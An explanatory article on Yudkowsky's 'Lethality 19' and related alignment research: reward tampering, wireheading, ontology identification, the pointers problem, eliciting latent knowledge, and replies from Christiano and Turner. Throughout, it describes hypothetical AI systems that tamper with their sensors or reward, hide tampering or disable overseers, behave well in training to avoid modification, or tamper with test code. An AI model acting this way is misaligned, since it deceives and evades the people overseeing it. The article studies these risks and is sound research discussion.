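# Lethality 19: the claim that no known method makes an AI care about reality rather than sense data

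## What item 19 says

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, published the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The essay gives about forty numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like those of 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hosts a slightly edited copy. Item 19 belongs to a group of items about alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

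In item 19, Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to train an AI to have goals about the world itself rather than about its sense data. A person who wants a clean kitchen has a goal of the first kind, and would not settle for a convincing photograph of one.

### How a score trains a system

Suppose a company trains a robot to clean floors. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, turns images from the robot's camera into motor commands. After each run, a ceiling camera photographs the floor, and a program uses the photograph to calculate a reward, a number that is higher when less dirt is visible. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning.

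A loss function plays a similar role when there is a known answer to compare with. If the network must also label stains as coffee or mud, the loss function measures how far each label is from the one a person supplied, and the algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The labels improve over many repetitions.

Neither calculation uses the dirt itself. The robot's sense data is whatever reaches it through its inputs, here mostly pixels. (Some designs also give the robot the reward number as an input, while in others only the learning algorithm uses it.) The state of the floor is a latent variable, a feature of the world that the robot cannot observe directly and has to infer from the pixels. The reward depends on the floor only through the ceiling photograph.

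*Environmental goals*, a page on Arbital, an older explanatory website that Yudkowsky contributed to, describes the same arrangement with an apricot on a plate, a video camera, and a human observer who presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. The arrangement works as long as only a real apricot gets the button pressed. It fails once the machine can easily make fake apricots, take over the button, or change what happens between the button and its own input.

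Arbital also states the problem in symbols, which can be applied to the robot. Let E₁ be 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is not, and let E₂ to Eₙ stand for everything else about the room, including the ceiling camera's lens and wiring. The robot receives a picture S, which depends on all of these, and a reward R. It then chooses an action A, which affects the room a moment later. During early training the engineers restrict A so that the robot cannot reach the lens or the wiring. The variables for those parts stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁. Then the engineers lift the restriction. With some settings of the lens and wiring, the robot can now get reward while the floor is still dirty, and more easily than by cleaning. Arbital expects ordinary training to teach the robot to clean in the early phase and to tamper in the later one, though this was untested when the page appeared.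 Arbital asks for a robot that instead behaves as though its goal were E₁ = 1 and uses its wider range of action to get floors cleaner.

Reward continues to adjust the robot in the later phase, so tampering that happens to be rewarded once will become more common, whatever the robot's goal was when the early phase ended. The expected failure therefore does not imply that the robot already aimed at R by then.

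### The wording

In item 19, Yudkowsky writes that there is "no known way" to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make something inside a system point at chosen things and events in the world that it cannot observe directly, as opposed to "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

The robot's goal "points" at the floor if the robot picks its actions by their expected effect on the floor, and at sense data if it picks them by their expected effect on the picture, or on the number computed from the picture. As long as cleaning is the only practical way to get a clean picture, both kinds of robot do the same things, and the engineers cannot tell from its behaviour which kind they have. The two kinds behave differently when there is another practical way to get a clean picture.

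Yudkowsky does not define "shallow" in item 19. The share of dark pixels in a photograph is plainly a shallow function of the photograph. A reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate a result, computes a much more complex function, though still from its inputs. His later phrase in the same item, "known direct functions of sense data", seems meant to cover both.

Yudkowsky argues that, on paper, current methods can at best align a system to direct functions of this kind. He writes that "All of these kill you if optimized-over by a sufficiently powerful intelligence", and imagines the system launching a surprise attack on humanity and then keeping permanent control of its reward button. His underlying point is that nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that guarantees the safety of the people outside the webcam. He calls the problem "a fact about the territory,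 not the map", meaning that it lies in the environment and would confront any optimiser.

### Two claims in one item

Item 19 conflates two claims that need different evidence. The observation claim is that no known function of sense data or reward is safe for a very capable system to maximise. The method claim is that no known training method reliably makes a system's goals refer to a chosen thing in the world.

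Whether the observation claim is true doesn't depend on neural networks. According to the claim, for any scoring rule that anyone knows how to write down, some possible state of the world gets a high score while the people in it are dead, and a capable enough maximiser will bring that state about if it is easier to reach or keep than the one the designers had in mind. An engineer who wrote the robot's program by hand, with "maximise the picture score" as its explicit goal, would face this problem without training anything.

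The method claim is about what engineers knew how to do in June 2022. A single training recipe that dependably produced robots that care about the floor itself, rather than their sense data about it, would refute the claim.

Either claim could be true without the other. If someone discovered such a recipe, but every score used in it would be disastrous to maximise, the observation claim would still be true. It would no longer matter much, because the finished robot would not maximise any of those scores. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, defends roughly this position in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. He argues that reward serves to shape how a system thinks, so nobody needs a function of sensory input that is safe to maximise.

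In the reverse case, a sensor is so well made that only a clean floor can produce its "clean" reading. A robot that cared only about the reading would then keep the floor clean, even though the engineers still had no idea how to make a robot care about anything beyond its inputs. Arbital warns that a robot that appears to have solved the toy problem may only have learned to optimise one unusually reliable input. It adds that real sensors are never that reliable, since a sufficiently advanced machine could put a television screen in front of any of them.

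Yudkowsky's conclusion that every target engineers know how to hit is lethal at high capability depends on two claims. The method claim is that the only targets they know how to hit are functions of the AI's inputs, and the observation claim is that all such targets are lethal at high capability. He needs both, because engineers could aim at the world itself if the method claim were false, and aiming at sense data might do no harm if the observation claim were false.

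A signed remark by Yudkowsky on the Arbital page helps clarify what would count as success under the method claim. It compares two research approaches. In one, the engineers find an algorithm that identifies the cause behind the sense data (the apricot, or the floor) and makes that cause the goal. In the other, they repeatedly train the machine not to interfere with its own reward signal. Yudkowsky thought the second approach was much closer to something researchers could try immediately, and worth trying, but suspected that it might instil only an aversion to one kind of interference by the machine itself. His test case is a stranger who starts interfering with the reward button. A machine whose goal is the apricot still has reason to produce apricots, but he was less hopeful about a machine that had learned only to avoid interfering with the button.

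### The limits Yudkowsky sets

Yudkowsky allows in item 19 that a trained system's goals may come to point at something in the environment "by accident". He adds that humans ended up pointing at their environments "at least partially", though they also have many motives directed at their own inner states. He says we lack control over what a system's goals point at.

An exchange in the comments under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes this clearer than the item does. A reader had argued that the human case is encouraging because it shows that a mind can reliably point at something complicated even when the process that built it specified only a few crude things. The reply was that humans do point at some complicated things, but "not via a process that suggests an analogous way" to make natural selection or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training) produce a mind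 that points at things an outsider has specified. Another commenter paraphrased this as saying that minds can care about reality, but nobody knows how to make one care about a particular part of it, and the reply was "Yes!"

The claim also allows that an AI can know about the floor. Item 21 of the list is relevant here. When the robot's belief about the mud is wrong, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that has matched the score on every test so far but would differ from it elsewhere. A system might therefore model the floor, the camera and the engineers in great detail and still have a goal about the wrong one.

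Yudkowsky writes in the preamble that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle", which applies to the whole list. He supposes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He compares this to the history of activation functions, the small formulas inside a neural network. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which was fragile, until researchers found that a far simpler formula, max(x, 0), worked much better. He expects the makers of the first dangerous AGI to be working with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, and to get only one attempt.

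He also sets a low bar for success. He would be satisfied with an AGI that carried out some decisive engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Item 19 therefore does not require an AI whose goals match human values exactly. It does not specify how precisely a goal would have to point at people's survival to meet this standard.

Some readers who accepted the method claim thought the gap was narrow. One researcher, in a point-by-point response to Yudkowsky, agreed that nobody had done this in practice but thought the distance "might not be too great". The researcher suggested training a network to contain a model of the environment, with hidden states that generate observations, and requiring the model both to predict well and to fit a prior hypothesis about how the world is structured. If the hypothesis guarantees that the model represents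 what people care about, designers have something definite to point at. The proposal was an untested sketch, so it doesn't refute the method claim as a description of 2022.

### The neighbouring items

Yudkowsky opens the part of the list on alignment by mocking the idea that a loss function is a wish, which a genie will grant to anyone with enough computing power. His main reason for rejecting this idea, given in item 16, is that training hard on an exact loss function does not create a goal of minimising that loss inside the system. His evidence is that evolution selected human ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who mostly do not pursue that goal. In item 17 he argues more generally that engineers have no systematic way to put a chosen inner property into a system or verify that it is there, because they can score only outward behaviour, and a deceptive system could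 behave the same way. The researcher who thought the gap narrow also accepted this, but attributed it to mathematicians not yet understanding why deep learning generalises as it does, and thought a better theory would let engineers predict some inner properties in advance.

Item 18 moves the subject from the system to the signal. A human pressing a reward button does not reliably show that the machine behaved well, because the machine can also get the button pressed by deceiving the human or by replacing the human with something else that presses it. Item 20 covers the case without tampering. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that perfectly learns what they approve of learns their errors along with their preferences.

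In item 19, Yudkowsky extends item 18's complaint about human-generated reward to every direct function of a system's inputs, so adding a camera or rating more carefully does not escape it. He also denies that anyone knows how to make a clean floor itself the robot's goal, with reward serving only as a clue to whether the floor is clean. Someone who had read only as far as item 18 might propose this as the obvious remedy for an untrustworthy reward.

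Items 16 and 19 are in tension. In item 16, Yudkowsky claims that trained systems do not end up pursuing the loss function. In item 19, he warns about a machine that seizes its reward button and holds it forever, but such a machine would have adopted its training signal as a goal very faithfully. His phrasing suggests how he would reconcile the two. In item 18 he writes "even if" the system ends up perfectly aligned to the reward signal, and in item 19 he refers to whatever goal "accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over". On this reading, the items form a dilemma in which training instils either its own score as the goal, which is lethal to maximise, or some other goal that nobody chose.

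The dilemma is consistent, but it makes the reward-button scenario a description of one branch rather than a forecast. It also undercuts item 19's statement that current methods, to the extent they work at all, work for functions of sense data and reward. Turner challenges this statement in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, asking "how do I get agents to care about sensory observables and reward data?" Nobody knows how to ensure that either. If items 16 and 17 are right, engineers in 2022 could not reliably aim a robot at either its reward or the floor, and the claim that no method is known applies more broadly than Yudkowsky stated.

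## The theoretical case: wireheading and the pointers problem

### The webcam argument

Yudkowsky's remark about the webcam in item 19 summarizes a short argument. Two different states of the world can produce the same camera image, i. In state g, the floor is clean and everyone in the building is well. In state b, everyone is dead and a screen in front of the ceiling camera displays a clean floor. Any scoring rule f that reads only the image gives both states the same score, f(i), so a system that ranks outcomes by f cannot prefer g to b. A more sophisticated f does not help, because even a reward model with billions of parameters returns one number for one image.

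A tie alone does not lead to disaster, because the system has a reason to prefer b only if b is easier to reach or keep. It might be, since living people can move the camera or cut the power. Yudkowsky also asserts without proof that some lethal b could produce every high-scoring image, though this is hard to dispute for a camera, because a screen placed in front of it could show any image.

Rules that use more than images are an exception. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area but can also stick fake pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A scoring rule based on the full record of the agent's actions could give reward only if the agent moves up one square, then right, then stops. The fake pictures would then be useless, since fetching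 them takes different steps. A rule like this exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, but to write it the designers must already know the plan, and they could then program the plan directly. Because such rules exist, it would be false to claim that there is no safe function of a system's inputs and actions, but Yudkowsky claims only that nobody knows one.

### What tampering is worth

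The score cannot distinguish g from b, but that alone does not show that a system would choose b. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the observed reward, which is the number the system receives. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove a short lemma about systems that maximise observed reward, then test the lemma by training language models.

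Rewards in the lemma lie between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ, the discount, is below 1. Africa and Ting assume that one action, tampering, yields an expected observed reward of exactly 1 whatever the state of the world, and that the system can take it at every step. Honest actions affect the observation only by changing the world. None of them yields more than a cap r, which is below 1 because even a good robot misses some dirt. With r = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, the options compare as follows:

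- Tampering at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- One honest step followed by permanent tampering is worth at most 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7.
- Honest work throughout is worth at most 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7.

The discounted total reward cannot exceed 10, because no step gives a reward above 1. A single honest step leaves the total at least 0.3 below that maximum, or 1 − r in general. This gap does not depend on the discount, so a more patient system has no more reason to be honest than an impatient one.

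The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, since a maximiser will take an action that always yields the maximum reward if every alternative yields less. It is more useful as a list of assumptions, at least one of which must be false for a maximiser to choose a different action.

An agent can prefer to tamper with its observations without being certain that tampering is possible. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had earlier imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. Bill Hibbard sets out their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most 0.7P + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds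 about 0.77, and exploration can push P close to 1 if the box exists. Hibbard notes that these arguments are formal in style but are not complete proofs.

The assumption that tampering always succeeds matters more. Suppose the engineers catch the first attempt with probability p and switch the robot off for good, while an attempt they miss secures full reward forever. Tampering then has an expected reward of 10(1 − p), compared with 7 for honest work, so it is the better choice only if p is below 0.3. A weak robot with alert engineers gets more reward by cleaning the floor. A stronger one could lower p by hiding the attempt or by disabling the engineers first, which is how Yudkowsky argues that a reward button can lead to a surprise attack on humanity.

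Africa and Ting also assume that the system maximises observed reward. Their lemma gives no reason to think that training produces such a system. Item 16 of Yudkowsky's list suggests that training usually won't, and several of his critics deny outright that it does. The lemma therefore supports the observation claim but does not affect the method claim.

### Scoring the model instead of the picture

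If engineers can write the goal by hand, they have some defences. For example, the cleaning robot could plan by predicting the photographs that each option would produce and scoring them with its current reward program. A plan to rewrite the program so that it always outputs 1 would then get a low score, because the predicted photographs show a dirty floor. But a plan to tape a picture of a clean floor over the ceiling camera's lens would get a full score. Scoring plans with the current program therefore removes the incentive to corrupt the program, but not the incentive to corrupt what the robot sees.

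Hibbard proposes to close the second route by defining utility over the agent's model of the world, which the agent infers from its actions and observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges that they are reasonably happy. That judgement is about the dogs as his mental model represents them, and a film of happy dogs would not change it, because he knows what films are.

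Hibbard's first worked example is a toy world with three hidden switches that follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a one per cent chance that one of them is flipped. The agent can read two of the switches, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both readings with any values. If it did, it would miss the occasional errors in the pattern, its guesses would drift towards chance, and its expected utility would fall towards 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone. The result depends on the randomness, because in a fully predictable world an agent that had already learned the pattern would gain nothing by continuing to look. Hibbard gives examples but does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

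Designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard has them write a description that the agent later matches against the model. In the toy world, "the variable that neither reading shows" picks out exactly one switch. In a richer world, a description might match several things or nothing, and Hibbard says that the agent then fails or keeps searching. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which assumes that the agent can find both John Smith and health in whatever model it has built.

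Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, and they show that it can fail when the encoding of those beliefs changes. One predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's model switches from one encoding to the other, a fixed reward function will start to reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Ordinary further training could cause this switch without any tampering.

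They conclude that rewards based on beliefs solve the problem only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may earn high reward by acquiring beliefs that the reward function misinterprets, just as it could with misleading webcam pictures. They do identify designs that give the agent no incentive to alter its own predictive model, and the correct interpretation stays the same as long as that model does. But the engineers would still have to work out which of the robot's internal numbers represent a clean floor.

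### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* separates this difficulty from the vagueness of "clean" and "healthy". The task is to describe a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon whose atoms each have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program doesn't need to capture human values.

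Another Arbital page, *Ontology identification*, works through the obvious attempt using AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. To make AIXI pursue diamonds, its designers would need a way to count the diamonds represented inside those programs. But the only part of such a program that anyone knows how to read is its output, a prediction of the bits arriving from AIXI's webcam. The program may also contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the Earth, but in an unknown format. The designers could instead make the goal webcam pictures of diamonds, but AIXI would then build a machine to seize the webcam and show it those pictures.

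The next attempt restricts the agent's hypotheses to one format. Suppose the designers know the physics of about 1900 and allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Carbon is type 6 in every hypothesis, so the utility function can count type-6 atoms with bonds to exactly four other type-6 atoms. But the real universe follows nuclear and quantum physics. For an agent that can consider only universes of classical atoms, the simplest explanation of quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. It is indifferent to diamonds in our universe because they contain no carbon of the kind it counts. It is hard to predict what such an agent would do.

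A person who learned nuclear physics would decide that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along. The Arbital page calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. After discovering neutrons, the agent must also decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon, and its old goal does not settle the question. The agent could fall back on asking its programmers, but it would have to identify them in its new model too.

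A practical system would meet this problem long before it discovered new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the general situation an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a model treats as existing, and the crisis occurs when an agent finds that the ontology of its model or goal differs from that of the real world.

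The Arbital page also suggests a research direction, though not a solution. Designers could restrict the agent to causal models, in which "the cause of this picture of a diamond" has a definite meaning, and rerun the search for diamonds each time the model changes. This is far from how engineers train neural networks, whose internal format nobody chooses.

### The pointers problem

Designers can at least write down a definition of a diamond. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers goals defined only within a person's picture of the world. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person would much prefer a world without it, but doesn't notice it in the snapshots and ranks that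 world about equal to a similar one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the snapshots include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that people mainly dislike seeing mass graves on the news.

The webcam argument applies to a human judge. Even a very wise person who ranks worlds by their snapshots is computing a function of the snapshots. Wentworth considers asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead, but finds that this also fails. People cannot predict all of an action's consequences, their beliefs about the world may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into their picture of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

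Wentworth uses a simple mathematical model to trace these failures to a single source. A person chooses actions to maximise expected utility, where utility is a function of latent variables in the person's model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person acts on estimates of these variables but cares about their true values. For example, they want their friends to actually be happy, not just to believe their friends are happy. An AI that helps this person needs access to the variables, and Wentworth gives three reasons it may lack that access.

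The variables a person cares about may not correspond to anything in the AI's model, or in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The person may also never have estimated the variables. Someone can value the happiness of a stranger in another country without ever thinking about that stranger, and their choices would not reveal this concern, because none of those choices affect the stranger. Finally, the person's observations may not be enough to determine the variables. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily and never find out.

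The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth says that an AI using the person's model would inherit the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in every case. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree yields information about others, so "tree" refers to a pattern that exists in the world.

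Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, thought that readers were running several difficulties together. He lists five:

- People cannot evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what a better evaluation of their values would be.
- Designers have to direct a system at human values with far less information than a full description of them.
- Behaviour is consistent with many different sets of values.
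- The AI's ontology may differ from the human one.
- A system that is still learning what people value may have an incentive to change what they value.

Demski thinks Wentworth is mainly describing the mismatch of ontologies, mixed with some of the difficulty about evaluation. Demski's own example, depression, is more useful than the ghosts. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model every part of the cluster and have no variable for depression. It should not respond by convincing people that they are cured or by using people's cruder model.

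Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski prefers to ask what the human has grounds to believe about the AI. A patient can reasonably trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge depression better than the patient can, and people might similarly come to believe that an AI's estimates track the true state of depression. The estimates must track the true state as people conceive of it, because an AI that aimed only to agree with people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them. This clarifies what success would mean, but it does not tell an engineer how to build such a system.

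Demski also separates an easy wireheading problem from a hard one. In the easy problem, the AI seizes its own reward. He thinks designers can solve this by having the agent evaluate plans directly instead of predicting reward. In the hard problem, the AI manipulates people until their values are easier to satisfy, which it could do even if it pointed perfectly at "whatever these people value".

### When translation is guaranteed

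*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) has since made some mathematical progress. It studies when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, given only that both make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. It assumes that each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that once the variable's value is known, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Under that assumption, the guarantee holds exactly when the first agent's variable can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Temperature is the standard example. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be worked out from either part, and their remaining details are unrelated.

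Half of the proof is short. The second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, because either one accounts for the connection between them. So a variable that is guaranteed to be recoverable from any latent variable the second agent might use must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that in practice concepts converge a good deal. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret. This weakens the fear that an AI's model would have no place for the things people care about. Their theorem, though, covers only facts that show up in more than one place, and such facts do not always exist. When the observations are Wentworth's snapshots, the theorem does not cover the hidden genocide, because no single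 snapshot reveals it. Tampering can also put a fact outside the theorem. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the floor from two cameras, each may reveal whether the floor is clean until someone puts a screen in front of one camera. Even where a translation must exist, somebody still has to find it. Paul Christiano's work on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to report what it knows, addresses a closely related task.

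### How item 19 differs from the pointers problem

Wentworth's problem is how to specify the target. He treats inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers chose, as a separate matter, and Everitt and colleagues also analyze only the choice of objective. Item 19 covers both specifying the target and inner alignment. Its requirement for the target is also looser, since any chosen thing in the environment would do, including a diamond or a clean floor.

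Suppose engineers solved the specification half for the floor by finding a formula that correctly identified from the robot's internal model whether the floor was clean, even as the model changed. If they could build a planner by hand that maximised this formula, the robot would care about the floor. Using the formula as the reward in ordinary training would give them a much better measure to train on, but it still wouldn't reliably make cleanliness the robot's goal.

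Demski sees a small element of inner alignment in the pointers problem because a system can explain its past rewards by either the reward button or the completed task, and both explanations may fit its experience almost equally well. He suggests that feedback on how the system reasons, as well as on what it does, could favour the explanation its designers intended. Feedback on behaviour alone would not be enough, because a system that has only learned to predict its graders can receive the same feedback, as noted in a reply under his post. These arguments cannot settle whether training tends to produce such a system.

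## Replies from Christiano and shard theory, and the example of human minds

### What Christiano accepts

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list within two weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before that he led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. His post doesn't separately rebut item 19, and he mostly agrees with Yudkowsky on its subject.

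Christiano's fourteenth point of agreement is close to the observation claim. He thinks there is probably no physically implemented reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. Yudkowsky says only that nobody knows of one. The words "physically implemented" also rule out the safe scoring rule in Everitt and colleagues' grid world, because some computer has to run that rule and an arbitrarily smart AI could interfere with the computer.

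Christiano is most hopeful about training on a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". The cleaning robot's ceiling camera never improves, so a robot that keeps learning will eventually be able to fool it. An evaluator that improved as fast as the robot might keep detecting the picture taped over the lens. This proposal accepts the observation claim and is meant to keep any system from getting far ahead of the evaluator that scores it.

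He also agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants reward, and he adds a reason why good scores are weak evidence of motives. Suppose the robot wants to stack chairs and understands that the engineers will alter any robot that scores badly. It then has a reason to clean floors throughout training, so that it keeps its influence. Past some level of capability, a very wide range of goals would lead to the same good behaviour and therefore the same loss. This supports the method claim, but it would equally hinder an engineer who wanted the robot to care about its reward.

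### Eliciting latent knowledge

In a footnote to his post, Christiano calls an AI's ability to manipulate goals defined by sense data "a serious obstruction" to using machine learning for what people care about. This problem is the first of ten difficulties he takes from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which concerns questions whose answers people cannot check.

Suppose someone tapes a picture of a clean floor over the ceiling camera's lens, and the robot sees this happen through its own camera. The robot's internal model now includes a dirty floor, while the engineers see a clean one. The engineers want to train a second network, a reporter, to read the robot's internal state and answer "Is the floor clean?" To train it, they need examples with correct answers, which they can supply only for cases they can judge themselves, for example from the ceiling photographs.

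At least two procedures fit those examples. The reporter could find the robot's estimate of the floor and translate it into yes or no. It could also predict what a person looking at the photograph would say. The answers match whenever people judge correctly, but when the lens is covered, the translating reporter answers "no" and the predicting reporter answers "yes".

Christiano gives several reasons to expect training to favour predicting what a person would say over telling the truth. People make mistakes, and wherever they mislabel an example, prediction scores better. Perfect labels would not solve this, because an AI that understands the world already has a model of people, which training can quickly put to use. Even an AI with no such model might learn prediction more easily. If its picture of the world is complex and alien enough, learning from scratch what a human would say is faster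 and simpler than learning to translate that picture into human terms. Christiano concludes that engineers can't count on gradient descent to find the translation.

One possible remedy is to train the AI so that honesty is the easiest strategy, and then penalise long computations. This works only if the training questions are hard enough that every alternative to honesty requires long computations, and Christiano knew of no proposal that achieved this. Most of the other methods he knew of seemed to work only for questions that people could answer themselves with much more computing power.

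These arguments concern what gradient descent would tend to find in very capable systems, and the post supports them by reasoning alone. If they are right, having the correct latent variable in the AI's model is not enough, because the engineers' labels still depend on what people can see. A working reporter would give the engineers a much better score to train on, though the AI could still learn some other goal from that training.

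### What he disputes

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how much follows from the lack of a method in 2022. He thinks researchers "mostly don't know how hard the problem is", because society has put very little effort into it. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that accepts correction, but he does not think this is much evidence that none exists. He thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning about how systems behave outside their training conditions is roughly right on many points, but too imprecise to support several steps of inference.

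Christiano agrees that the first attempt to align a dangerous system has to succeed, but he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments before then. They could, for example, study why a weak robot covers its camera in a sealed room. He also expects developers to continue training as capability gradually rises, and doubts that training will involve a sudden jump like the one in Arbital's example, where the engineers lift all the robot's restrictions at once.

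Christiano also calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a network mean, though he agrees that it is hard. Success would matter for item 19 because it might let engineers distinguish a robot that cares about the floor from one that cares about the picture while the two still behave identically.

Christiano says he mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them. None of them includes a method, so they don't refute the claim that no method was known in 2022, but they give reasons to doubt that it would stay true. He also sees a reason to worry, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it.

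In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid, because it rewards an AI for scoring well and does not teach it to genuinely help people.

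The takeover estimate also depends on things like how fast companies proceed, so it is a poor measure of what he thinks about item 19. The summary of a later interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, is more informative. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, to help for the next few generations of models. In 2022 he had written that no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of iteration. After four years of iteration, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

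### Turner's reply

Turner's view that alignment does not need a score that is safe to maximise rests on his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay makes two central claims, which *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes and accepts in a narrower form. The first is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The second is that reward serves to "chisel" ways of thinking into the network, not to express how good an outcome is.

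In the robot's case, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the actions before a high reward. If the robot approached a patch of floor because part of its network had detected mud, the update strengthens the connection between detecting mud and approaching it. This doesn't require the network to have a concept of reward, and a robot that never receives the reward number as an input may not have one.

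Turner describes a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and starts by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not value lifted paws for their own sake, and nobody would judge the treats by asking what would happen if the dog maximised paw-lifting. Similarly, a photograph score that would be disastrous to maximise might still train a good robot if it reinforces the right computations at the right times.

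Turner's account also suggests a reply to Arbital's expectation that the robot will tamper once the restrictions are gone. Suppose early training has given the robot a motive to clean floors. When it considers covering the lens, it can foresee that the floor would stay dirty and that the resulting reward would make it more inclined to cover lenses in future. Its present motive therefore gives it a reason to leave the lens alone. Turner makes the general argument using an AI that values bananas, and says the argument is not airtight.

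The argument starts from a robot that already cares about the floor, but Lethality 19 claims that nobody can reliably produce such a robot. Turner concedes that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligent agent values compatible with human ones, and he regards the risk of training in the wrong values as the main difficulty. He also argues that making an AI care about sense data is just as hard, but this does not help engineers choose a system's goals.

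One critic objects that Turner's claim about reward applies only to a narrow class of agents that excludes people and language models. A language model that has read about reinforcement learning has a concept of reward, so the robot example may not apply well to it. A commenter on Turner's later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, describes an intermediate case. Some models seem to want to "solve the task", where tampering with the testing code counts as solving it. The commenter doubts that such a model would seize control of its reward, but thinks a stronger version of this motive could be unsafe for similar reasons.

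### The example of human minds

Turner's best evidence that sensory reward can produce motives about the world comes from people. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, according to which reward builds many motives, or shards, each active in particular contexts. A genome cannot describe a particular child's family or dog, but it can build circuits that respond to crude signals such as sweetness, warmth and pain. The child's brain forms concepts of dogs and people as it learns to predict what it will perceive next. When the child enjoys playing with the dog, reward strengthens motives that use the concept "dog".

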